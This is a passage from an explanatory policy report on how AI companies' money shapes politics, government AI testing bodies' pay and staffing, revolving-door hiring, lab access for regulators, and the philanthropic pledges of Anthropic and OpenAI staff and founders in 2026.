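| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in his primary | Evans lost to Rutinel |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary | Marques lost |
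| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary | Ricketts won |

The Republican lost in eight of the nine races, whichever group was involved and whichever side it took. Democrats won control of Congress that night (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The national swing explains these results at least as well as AI money does. AI may have contributed to the swing. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline", and voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But AI ranked only 29th among 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people that Rogelberg cited before the summer.

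### Conviction or protection?

Critics say Anthropic supports regulation because regulation benefits the company. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused it in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The economic argument is that complying with a law costs a small company nearly as much as a large one, so established companies may welcome rules that keep newcomers out. Anthropic's supporters reply that its founders worried about AI long before they had a business to protect.

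Both could be true. The economist Bruce Yandle described such alliances in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays survived because they had the support of both Baptists, who thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who did more business when shops were closed.

SB 53 and the final RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, including the donors' own employers. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A startup with ten employees has almost no obligations under either law. The laws would be a strange choice for Anthropic if it wanted to keep newcomers out, because they burden Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and exempt nearly every company that might challenge them.

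The laws also place a light burden on the companies, so supporting them is weaker evidence of conviction. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published similar plans before the laws required them. The RAISE Act's largest fine is $3 million, about what Anthropic spent on computing every hour and a half in the first half of 2026. A company gives up very little by supporting such a law, and may gain a little if a less prepared rival has to catch up.

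The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed was tougher than the final law. It would have barred a lab from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, and could have blocked an Anthropic product launch. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had the bill weakened before she signed it. CNBC reports that Leading the Future supports the final law and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stronger one. Donors who defended him were therefore supporting someone who had tried to restrict what their employer could release. That is better evidence of conviction than support for the final law, though they may also simply have wanted an ally in Congress.

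Financial self-interest is a more plausible motive for founders than for staff. If a donor owns a fraction f of her company, a gift of G dollars pays for itself only if it raises the company's value by more than

G / f

An Anthropic employee with $10 million in shares owns about 0.0009% of the company. If she gives a candidate $7,000, Anthropic's value would have to rise by about $770 million for her to break even. Someone with $44 million in shares who gave $1 million would need a rise of $25 billion. Neither donation makes sense as an investment. Amodei owns more than 2% of Anthropic, so his $1 million donation would pay for itself if it added $44 million, or 0.004%, to the company's value. Brockman's $25 million donation would need to add at most about $1 billion to OpenAI's value, or less than 0.1%. A favourable law could realistically add that much in either case. This doesn't prove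 that either man was thinking about his shares, and Amodei has pledged to give most of his away.

The calculation makes greed a poor explanation for most staff gifts, but it doesn't rule out bias. An Anthropic employee may sincerely believe in rules that happen to suit her employer. OpenAI's dissenting donors are more informative, because in early 2026 they clearly disagreed with the company president's politics and had no obvious career advantage to gain. They gave to the same candidates as Anthropic's staff, so some people at the labs would evidently support these rules whoever employed them.

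The same test applies to Leading the Future. A national law weaker than the state ones would free OpenAI from duties it now has, and Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz both own part of OpenAI. Andreessen Horowitz argues that a patchwork of state laws hurts startups, although SB 53 and the RAISE Act largely exempt them. The firm may fear that states will lower the thresholds later, or that rules for big developers will raise the price of the models its startups depend on. OpenAI has since moved away from its investor's view, endorsing a strong Illinois safety bill, SB 315, and suggesting that it could serve as a model for federal law along with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

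### What the money changed

Leading the Future's change of position is easier to see than its effect on any election. In 2025 it and its nonprofit ran a $10 million campaign for a federal law overriding state AI rules. By June 2026 the network had endorsed the RAISE Act, and the nonprofit had endorsed SB 315 shortly after OpenAI did. Carson says pressure from Public First made OpenAI distance itself from the network. But OpenAI's staff had also complained, and the White House had grown more interested in regulating frontier models over the same months. Nobody outside the company can tell which of these mattered most. The staff complaints cost no money and came shortly before the June statement.

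The money's effect on legislation is even harder to show. Hochul weakened the RAISE Act after Leading the Future threatened Bores but before it spent much against him. OpenAI, Google and others were also lobbying her. By July, Republicans in Congress had tried several times to override state AI laws and failed each time, despite the network's support. Crypto donors seemed to do better. Fairshake spent heavily in 2024, and Congress passed a major crypto law the next year, but Trump had also campaigned as a supporter of the industry.

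Some candidates have found it useful to campaign against AI money. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, refused to drop an AI transparency bill when the White House pressed him to. He attacked AI super PACs throughout his campaign for the state senate and won, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). By October, even Sam Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

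## How do the pay gap and job moves affect regulators?

Whatever AI laws politicians pass, someone in government has to check whether a lab's safety claims are true. In the United States this is mainly the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the European Union has the AI Office. Only the AI Office is strictly a regulator, because it can demand information from companies and fine them. The American and British bodies test models and advise their governments. All three compete with the labs for staff but pay much less than the labs do.

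### Pay, staff and budgets

CAISI offered $120,579 to $195,200 for an AI research scientist in December 2025, according to *Apply on USAJobs*, a notice from its parent agency, NIST. Britain's AI Security Institute offers £65,000 to £145,000 to people who test models' safeguards, according to its September 2026 advert, *Misuse Red Team*. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the office's recent adverts offered $55,000 to $120,000, on which EU staff pay very little tax.

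| Body | Advertised technical pay | Staff | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | $120,579 to $195,200 | Probably a few dozen | $10 million a year |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 | About 250, of whom 90 technical | About $80 million a year |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000 | More than 140, of whom over 40 in AI safety | €46.5 million at the start |

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports the office's staff numbers from a reply to the European Parliament. The British count dates from August 2025. The EU range covers ordinary posts, but the AI Office has also advertised jobs up to grade AD12 (European Commission, 2025), which pays well over €100,000 a year.

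At $1.35 to the pound, the top British and American salaries are almost identical, but Britain has about 90 technical staff and CAISI can't afford nearly as many. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that an expert at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year including overheads, so $10 million pays for about 29 people.

CAISI's size therefore depends mostly on budget choices. The Institute for Progress thinks CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, put the figure close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million, even while cutting NIST's laboratory funding by 14% (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026).

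Britain also found a way around its own pay rules. Almost half of the top salary is a technical allowance paid on top of the normal civil service rate. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many roles, while the AI Office can hire only EU citizens. Transformer reported that the AI Office's hiring took months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office's latest call, for about 40 posts in 2027, offers one-year contracts that it can extend to six years at most (European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026)).

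British pay is also limited. The total for each level was the same in September 2026 as in an April 2025 advert, Jobijoba's *Societal Resilience Data Scientist / Research Scientist*, because the allowance fell by as much as the base salary rose.

### What a tester gives up

Suppose an experienced tester could earn a $300,000 salary at a lab. That is plausible because many roles at OpenAI start above $200,000. In December 2025, the company also advertised a job running its work on dangerous model abilities at $555,000 plus equity. In addition to salary, OpenAI's stock pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025. A few very large grants may raise that average, so the table also shows a tester who receives only a quarter of it.

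| Public employer, top advertised pay | Lab salary alone | With a quarter of average equity | With average equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, $195,200 | 1.5 times as much | 3.5 times | 9 times |
| UK AI Security Institute, about $196,000 | 1.5 times as much | 3.4 times | 9 times |
| EU AI Office, $120,000 | 2.5 times as much | 5.6 times | 15 times |

If salary were the only difference, a committed person might well accept the lower pay, especially in Britain, where the institute also pays about £22,000 a year into a top-level employee's pension. Once average equity is included, four years at CAISI instead of OpenAI would cost that person about $6.4 million before tax. Federal pay tops out at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. Governments could probably match the salary by changing their pay rules, but they have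 no shares to offer.

### Experts whom governments can't hire or keep

A similar pay gap opened up in finance. In *Wages and Human Capital in the U.S. Finance Industry* (2012), Thomas Philippon and Ariell Reshef compared pay in finance with pay elsewhere from 1909 to 2006. Finance workers earned about as much as other people with the same education until 1990, but 50% more by 2006. In an earlier version, Philippon and Reshef argued that regulators could no longer attract and keep skilled people, and that this helped explain their failure to control the banks. The wage data are strong, but the paper didn't measure whether the pay gap made regulation worse.

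Philip Bond and Vincent Glode worked out how such a gap would affect who becomes a regulator in *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (2014). In their model, people differ in ability and choose between a bank and a regulator, and some get a personal benefit from public work. Put simply, someone chooses the public job if

G + m > L

where G is the public salary, L is the private pay and m is what the public work is worth to her. For the CAISI tester, m would have to be about $105,000 a year on salary alone and $1.6 million with average equity. L is highest for the most able people, so they are the hardest for a regulator to get. In a boom L rises, the best regulators leave for the banks, and misconduct increases. A longer version of the model has young regulators learning on the job, after which the best of them move to banks in mid-career.

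This model shows what follows from its assumptions, not what has happened at AI agencies. It also leaves out people who are already rich. A former lab employee with $10 million may not care much about another $1.6 million, so she may be easier to hire than a talented graduate with student debt. Lab wealth could therefore bring experts into government as well as draw them away, though nobody has published a count of either group.

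Politics can also drive people out, whatever they earn. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. The department replaced him while he was still starting the job, saying it had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). In November CAISI still had no permanent head.

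### Officials who may want a job at a lab

The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts oversee. The usual worry is that officials will go easy on a company that might hire them. But the prospect of a job could also make officials tougher, because they can impress future employers with tough, skilful work.

Ed deHaan and colleagues tested both ideas in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). They followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting that the agency brought between 1990 and 2007. They judged toughness by how much money the SEC recovered, whether criminal charges followed and whether the SEC charged the chief executive. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had generally been tougher than those who did not. But there were signs of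 leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), by David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, also found little support for the usual worry that regulators go easy on banks that might hire them. It tracked a large sample of people who had worked for American banking regulators, and more of them moved to private jobs when enforcement was strict. This suggests that banks were hiring them for their knowledge of the rules. The finding doesn't show how any of them treated a future employer.

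Other studies did look at that, and found favouritism. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) examined analysts who went to work for companies whose debt they had rated. Shortly before they moved, their ratings of the future employer became more generous compared with other agencies' ratings of it. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found similar favouritism among American patent examiners, who granted more patents to firms that later hired them and were also lenient towards other firms they might have joined.

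The results may differ because the employers were different. Most of the SEC lawyers in deHaan's study could join law firms, which get more business when the SEC is tough. The analysts and examiners joined the companies they had judged, which had wanted favourable decisions. A government AI tester who joins a lab is more like the examiners.

But labs also hire people to break their models' safeguards, and a government tester shows labs she has that skill by breaking them. This gives her a good career reason to find flaws, but a much weaker one to say that a flaw is serious enough to delay a release. None of these studies covers AI officials, and there have probably been too few job moves so far to study them in the same way.

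### Seeing AI as the labs see it

Officials can also come to favour an industry without wanting a job in it. The legal scholar James Kwak called this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He wrote that it can happen when officials see people in the industry as like themselves, look up to them, or know them socially. He thought it would matter most on complicated questions, where the evidence doesn't settle the answer and officials have to rely on someone's judgement.

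The evidence that regulators become too deferential to the firms they supervise is thinner than the evidence on the revolving door. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why it had missed so much before the financial crisis. He interviewed its staff and concluded that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. His report describes only one institution, after the crisis, when people were looking for something to blame. It is also hard to tell whether an official has been captured or persuaded, since officials may agree with a bank because it is right.

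Most of the conditions Kwak listed exist in AI. Geoffrey Irving went from DeepMind to the British institute before he moved to a nonprofit. Jade Leung worked at OpenAI before she joined the institute and became an adviser to the prime minister. Simon Möller left Google for the AI Office's safety unit. Governments hired these people for their knowledge of how labs work, which is hard to get anywhere else.

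The direction of this influence isn't obvious, however. Lab culture includes the beliefs that a company can't slow down alone and that AI could kill everyone. An official who absorbed the second belief might want stricter rules than most companies do.

The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) criticises influence of this kind. It reports that Jason Matheny, a technology adviser in the Biden White House, hired staff who pushed for policies that Anthropic supported. Matheny and the staff had ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic, and some people called this a conflict of interest. But Matheny left the White House in June 2022, nine months before Anthropic released Claude, so the hiring was probably not meant to help the company's business. A shared outlook is a better explanation, and whether that counts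 as capture depends largely on whether the outlook was right.

### Who moved in 2025 and 2026

American law generally bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. Officials who own shares in an affected company can sell them, stay out of those matters or get a waiver, and up to $15,000 of listed shares in a company is exempt. Without a waiver, someone who joined CAISI with $10 million in Anthropic shares would have to sell nearly all of them before she could test Claude, and the lock-up currently prevents that. Officials who must sell can often postpone the capital gains tax.

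Former officials can never represent a company before the government on a specific matter they handled, such as a contract. Senior officials also can't lobby their old agency for a year. They can usually advise a new employer behind the scenes from the first day.

| Person | Move | Rules and shares |
|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of CAISI's predecessor to Anthropic, 2025 | US limits on contact with her former agency |
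| Tarun Chhabra | White House national security staff to Anthropic, 2025 | US limits on contact with former colleagues |
| Rishi Sunak | Former British prime minister to part-time adviser at Anthropic and Microsoft, 2025 | No lobbying of the British government for two years after leaving office. He said he would give his pay to charity |
| George Osborne | Former British finance minister to OpenAI, 2025 | The two-year limit had expired long before |
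| Dean Ball | White House science office to OpenAI, 2026 | He had left government about ten months earlier |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic to CAISI, 2026 | Replaced within days. He could not have worked on matters affecting any Anthropic shares he kept |

Sunak had set up the British institute in 2023. Ball helped shape the Trump administration's early AI policy and now leads an OpenAI team that works on public policy and the company's internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He also often criticizes the industry and the government, so OpenAI did not simply hire a supporter. These are well-known people, and the moves of ordinary testers and policy staff rarely make the news.

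Some people work for an AI company and the government at the same time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve, including Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's head of product, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer. They kept their company jobs and their financial interest in their employers' success. The Army said they would not work on projects involving those employers. A few days after the appointments, OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. There is no sign that Weil was involved, and such contracts take longer than a few days to arrange, but he was well placed to learn what the Army would want next.

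David Sacks advised the White House on AI as a temporary employee while keeping his venture capital firm. In late 2025, *The New York Times* counted at least 449 investments with ties to AI among his holdings. He had sold some stakes, had ethics waivers for others, and called the article misleading. He left the post in March 2026. That month, President Trump appointed Mark Zuckerberg, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and the investor Marc Andreessen to his council of science advisers. All three have billions of dollars at stake in AI, and the council is now preparing a report for Trump on its risks.

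### Who decides what testers can see

Government testers, however well paid, depend on labs for access to models. The British institute gets several frontier models before their release and shares its findings with the companies that made them. No British law obliges labs to cooperate, so any of them could stop providing access. An institute that published a harsh report might lose access to the next model, which gives it a reason to be tactful even if no lab makes a threat.

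Access in the United States is also voluntary. Under President Biden, leading labs agreed to share details of their models with CAISI's predecessor. In September 2026 President Trump asked labs for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and his administration has not said how it will check that they comply. Other agencies have less access. The Institute for Progress found that the agency that defends American infrastructure against cyberattacks still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release. The institute also describes official briefings as rare, general and "sanitized", because few people in government have the time or knowledge to ask for more.

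Since August 2026, labs have had to comply with the AI Office's requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models. The Office still needs staff who know what to ask for, because a lab can answer every question truthfully without revealing a worrying result that nobody asked about.

CAISI has a different problem, as it no longer publishes its results. In June, Senator Budd's office (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings from tests of frontier models. In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the new arrangement could lead officials to soften their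 findings to please the industry, while others thought it might bring CAISI more money and attention.

The labs don't seem to have asked for a weaker CAISI. OpenAI publicly called for it to have more money and support. OpenAI may have done this out of responsibility, or because it would rather deal with a single friendly federal tester than with fifty states.

### Advice and lobbying

Officials and politicians who lack their own experts have to get information from outside, and the labs readily provide it. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025. Meta spent about $26 million, though on many subjects besides AI. Together, the three companies spent more than three times CAISI's budget.

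Anthropic is also preparing for the next presidential election. It is hiring someone to offer "AI policy education" to candidates of both parties on equal terms, according to *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort* (Forlini, 2026). This person will prepare Anthropic's executives for those conversations and plan for the presidential transition. The team will also run the company's political funding, so candidates will know that the people teaching them about AI have some say over donations.

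Bruce Freed, who runs a nonprofit that studies corporate political spending, told Forlini that he had not seen such a formal programme before and thought it was an attempt to shape or prevent regulation. Katie Harbath, a technology policy consultant, thought Anthropic was starting early to build relationships with whoever is in the White House in 2029. Anthropic says it wants every serious candidate to understand AI and "the case for governing it well". Since the company publicly supports regulation, it is much more likely to be trying to influence the content of regulation than to prevent all of it. A candidate with no other source of expertise would find it hard to notice what Anthropic had left out.

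### Close to government but out of favour

All this contact has not protected Anthropic. By the middle of 2026 it had hired several former officials, and its staff knew many of the people who test AI for governments, but the Pentagon had still declared it a supply-chain risk. *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026) recounts that, according to sources who spoke to *The Washington Post*, officials forced Burns out of CAISI because he had worked at Anthropic.

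In June the Commerce Department issued an export control directive that in effect made Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over a weekend to argue against the directive. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's safety plans. The visit may have helped, but Anthropic would not have needed to make it if the company had captured its regulator.

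This had already happened to Anthropic, and the company warned investors in its prospectus that it could continue. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" over its position on safety. Anthropic also said that it could be "disproportionately or selectively targeted", according to Political Wire's *Anthropic Warns of Trump Backlash in IPO Filing* (2026), which notes that the prospectus did not name the president and that the company had no plans to change its behaviour. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) lists lost revenue and damage to Anthropic's reputation among the possible harms.

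These events are good evidence that hiring officials and offering advice don't guarantee a company favourable treatment. They are much weaker evidence that American oversight is independent, because a government that punishes companies for their opinions could also reward loyal ones.

Loyalty to Trump has not always helped companies, though. Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic with Zuckerberg, who worked hard to win Trump over while Meta faced a federal lawsuit that could have broken up the company. The administration still took Meta to trial in April 2025, and Meta prevailed only when a judge ruled in its favour that November.

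## Who decides where the donated wealth goes?

CAISI tests America's most capable AI models on about $10 million a year. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away shares worth $112 billion at the offer price, and its staff and the company have committed tens of billions more. A small part of that could pay for much more outside scrutiny of the labs than governments do. But most of the money has no deadline for being given away, and the people who choose the recipients are mostly the labs' own founders, staff and directors.

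### What each party has promised

| Commitment | Approximate value | Is it binding? | When can the money move? | Who chooses recipients? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic founders' pledge of 80% of their equity | $112 billion | No | Some shares from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 | Each founder |
| Anthropic staff pledges | $20 billion | Yes, once an employee has given the shares | Mostly from spring 2027 | Each employee |
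| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | The company's plan sets the terms | After the employee gives | Probably the employee |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | The fund has the shares but no duty to spend them | No timetable | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Foundation's 26% stake | Up to $325 billion | Charity law binds it to its purpose | No deadline for most of it | The foundation's board |

The Anthropic values use the $83 offer price, and the values for staff and the match are estimates. Anthropic's filing calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Canelakes (2026), *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few rich technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (Pollard (2026), *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable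 windfall*). He still expects AI donors to give faster than earlier ones, because they believe AI brings both extreme danger and great promise.

About half of Anthropic's staff take part in its donation programme. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged $23 billion and would draw $53 billion in matches, at $95 a share. That is an average match of 2.3 to 1, so about two-thirds of the pledged value must come from longer-serving employees, who will therefore direct most of this money. The match dilutes other shareholders' stakes because Anthropic issues new non-voting shares for it. Weinberg found the cost of the match in figures that the company gave prospective investors, and reported it in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*.

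The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. If that baseline is the offer price, as TechCrunch reported, the board could add the first 2%, worth about $42 billion, when the shares reach $124.50. On December 3 the shares were within 5% of that price.

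The fund is a limited liability company (LLC), not a charity, and Anthropic owns it outright. As an LLC, it can give to nonprofits or pay groups of people directly, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI, and it does not have to publish its grants as American charities do. Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The company pays for political advocacy separately, and had given Public First Action $40 million this year by late November, according to Canelakes.

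*How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) values the OpenAI Foundation's stake at $130 billion, which matches OpenAI's October 2025 valuation. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, the foundation's 26% stake would be worth $325 billion, or less if new shares have diluted it. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation promised $25 billion for curing diseases and for "AI resilience", which includes protecting society from AI's risks, but set no date for spending it all. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the following year, about 0.3% of its stake's current value. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

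### A deduction now, a grant later

Many donors will use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that specialises in holding other people's donations. The donor gives shares to the account and can never take them back. The charity then owns the shares but nearly always follows the donor's advice on which other charities to pay and when.

American tax law treats a gift of shares to a donor-advised fund as complete on the day the shares enter the account. If the donor has held the shares for more than a year, she can generally deduct their full market value from her taxable income, up to 30% of that income, and carry any excess forward for five years. She also never pays tax on the gain. A private foundation gives her more control, but the deduction for gifts of shares is limited to 20% of income. The foundation must also distribute about 5% of its assets each year, while donor-advised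 funds have no legal minimum distribution.

Suppose an engineer earns $4 million in 2027 from salary and newly vested stock. She also gives a donor-advised fund older shares that cost her $30,000 and are now worth $1 million. Since 2026, donors can deduct only the part of their giving that exceeds 0.5% of income, so she deducts $980,000. Donors in the top bracket save 35 cents in federal tax per dollar deducted, so she saves $343,000. If she had sold the shares instead, she would have paid about $231,000 in federal tax on the gain and kept $769,000. The gift therefore costs her about $426,000.

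No working charity has received anything yet. If she waits until 2032 and the account keeps the shares, a charity might get $500,000 if the price has halved, or $2 million if it has doubled. Her deduction is $980,000 either way. The government bears part of the cost in 2027, but she decides when the public benefits.

Donors may delay less than the rules allow. American donor-advised funds together pay out more than a fifth of their assets each year, although some accounts pay out nothing. Adam Nash, who runs Daffy, a donor-advised fund provider that works with Anthropic, told Pollard that AI employees "are giving now". He has an interest in saying so, but people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years have a good reason not to wait until 2040.

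### How much could reach AI safety?

Nobody publishes a reliable yearly total for AI safety spending, so any comparison needs assumptions. The British and American testing bodies together have about $90 million a year. Adding between a third and all of the EU AI Office's budget brings the government total to roughly $110 million to $140 million.

Coefficient Giving, the biggest charitable funder in the field, has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014, or about $650 million a year. If 15% to 40% of that goes to AI safety, and other donors add half as much again, nonprofits receive about $150 million to $400 million a year. The total would then be between $250 million and $550 million.

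The table shows estimates of what Anthropic's staff and founders might add. It leaves out the Public Benefit Fund because Anthropic says its safety research will stay inside the company and gives AI's effects on jobs as its main example of what the fund could address.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff gifts and company match | $33 billion, after the share price halves | $66 billion | $66 billion |
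| Founders' gifts | None | $56 billion, half the pledge | $112 billion |
| Share paid out each year | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of that for AI safety | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| **Money for AI safety each year** | **$33 million** | **$610 million** | **$7.1 billion** |

The middle case would more than double current spending, while the low case would add 13% at most. If a quarter of the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion went to work on AI's dangers, that would add another $250 million. In a widely circulated estimate, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe puts intended giving from leading American AI firms at $37 billion or more a year. One percent of that would be $370 million, about as much as the whole field may spend now.

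The share that will go to AI safety is the hardest number to guess. Some staff care most about other causes. *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has received gifts of about $100,000 and $50,000 from employees and is discussing gifts worth millions. Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell, which mostly funds global health, to $1 billion in July because it expected much more money for such work.

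### Money for work that governments neglect

Private money can pay for safety research that earns no revenue and that politicians don't want to fund. A charity can also publish a finding that embarrasses the White House, at a time when CAISI no longer publishes its results. But donations don't give a charity access to unreleased models, because the labs still decide who gets it.

Finding good uses for the money will be hard too. The Institute for Progress estimates that an expert costs $350,000 a year. At that rate, $610 million would pay for about 1,700 people, while Britain's institute has about 90 technical staff. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is preparing for larger donations by arranging a supply of $15 mobile phones so that more people can receive transfers. But an AI testing group that wants to grow has to compete for people whom OpenAI pays an average of $1.5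 million a year in stock. Some of the new money would probably raise the pay of existing experts before it produced more of them.

### Critics who depend on lab shareholders

A group that exists to criticise labs may hesitate to do so if its donors own lab shares. The best evidence for this kind of influence comes from other industries. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) compared American companies' charitable grants with the comments that companies and nonprofits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit was more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. Companies may choose groups that would have agreed with them anyway, so the money may not have changed anyone's mind, but in either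 case a regulator would be wrong to treat the two comments as independent opinions.

The evidence from individual cases is mixed. In 2017 the think tank New America dismissed Barry Lynn, who studied monopolies, two months after he praised a European fine on Google. New America had received more than $21 million from Google, its then chairman Eric Schmidt, and his family's foundation. New America denied that Google was the reason for the dismissal and said Lynn had not cooperated with colleagues.

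OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch AI's test of advanced mathematics, and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch did not disclose the funding until OpenAI announced a record score in December 2024. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch said its contract had restricted disclosure and admitted that it should have negotiated harder. The case shows that a funder can limit what an evaluator discloses, though it does not establish that the funding changed the score.

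The Future of Life Institute has kept up its criticism even though Jaan Tallinn, who helped to found it, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. In 2023 the institute called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Either could have cost Anthropic's shareholders a great deal. The institute's 2025 safety grades did put Anthropic first, with a C+, which could reflect favouritism or a real lead over the other labs.

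Some groups restrict what they accept. METR is one of the four organisations now assessing OpenAI's models from inside. By 2025 it had a policy of taking no payment from labs for its evaluations, though it accepted free model access and computing credits. Rules about company money don't automatically cover employees' personal gifts. Donor-advised funds can also pay charities anonymously, which keeps a charity from trying to please a donor it can't identify but also prevents readers of its reports from checking for a conflict of interest.

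Coefficient Giving's founders, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, were early investors in Anthropic. According to a spokesperson cited by Pollard, they moved their stake into a nonprofit last year to avoid profiting personally. But if the nonprofit keeps the shares, how much it can give away still depends on their value.

AI safety groups lost a major donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed. FTX financed the Future Fund, which had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes, and many grantees never received what they had been promised. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too much on any one funder. He expects mid-sized donors to matter more in future. A charity with 100 such donors can risk offending one of them, but if all 100 hold Anthropic shares, a crash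 in the share price would leave them all with less to give. Selling the shares soon after they are donated would largely solve this problem, and many donor-advised funds do so when no lock-up prevents it.

Association with the donors may also hurt the groups they fund politically. Olson reports that Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, attacked the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's charitable priorities and circulated a 2010 blog post by Dario Amodei comparing the deaths of adults and infants. Officials could dismiss sound evidence from a safety group because Anthropic's staff fund it.

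### Giving away shares and keeping the votes

Founders who give away most of their shares normally lose most of the votes that come with them. Anthropic's founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company. If they kept their pledge to give away 80%, their stake would fall to about 2%, but their special Class F share would still give them 50.1% of the general vote. A founder needs to keep only 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing to retain a say in how that vote is used (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*).

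Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, can vote some of the donated shares. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found two irrevocable proxies among the documents filed with the prospectus. A proxy is written permission to vote someone else's shares, and these let Amodei vote the shares of two charities. The charities get the money when they sell the shares, but until then they can't use the votes to oppose him.

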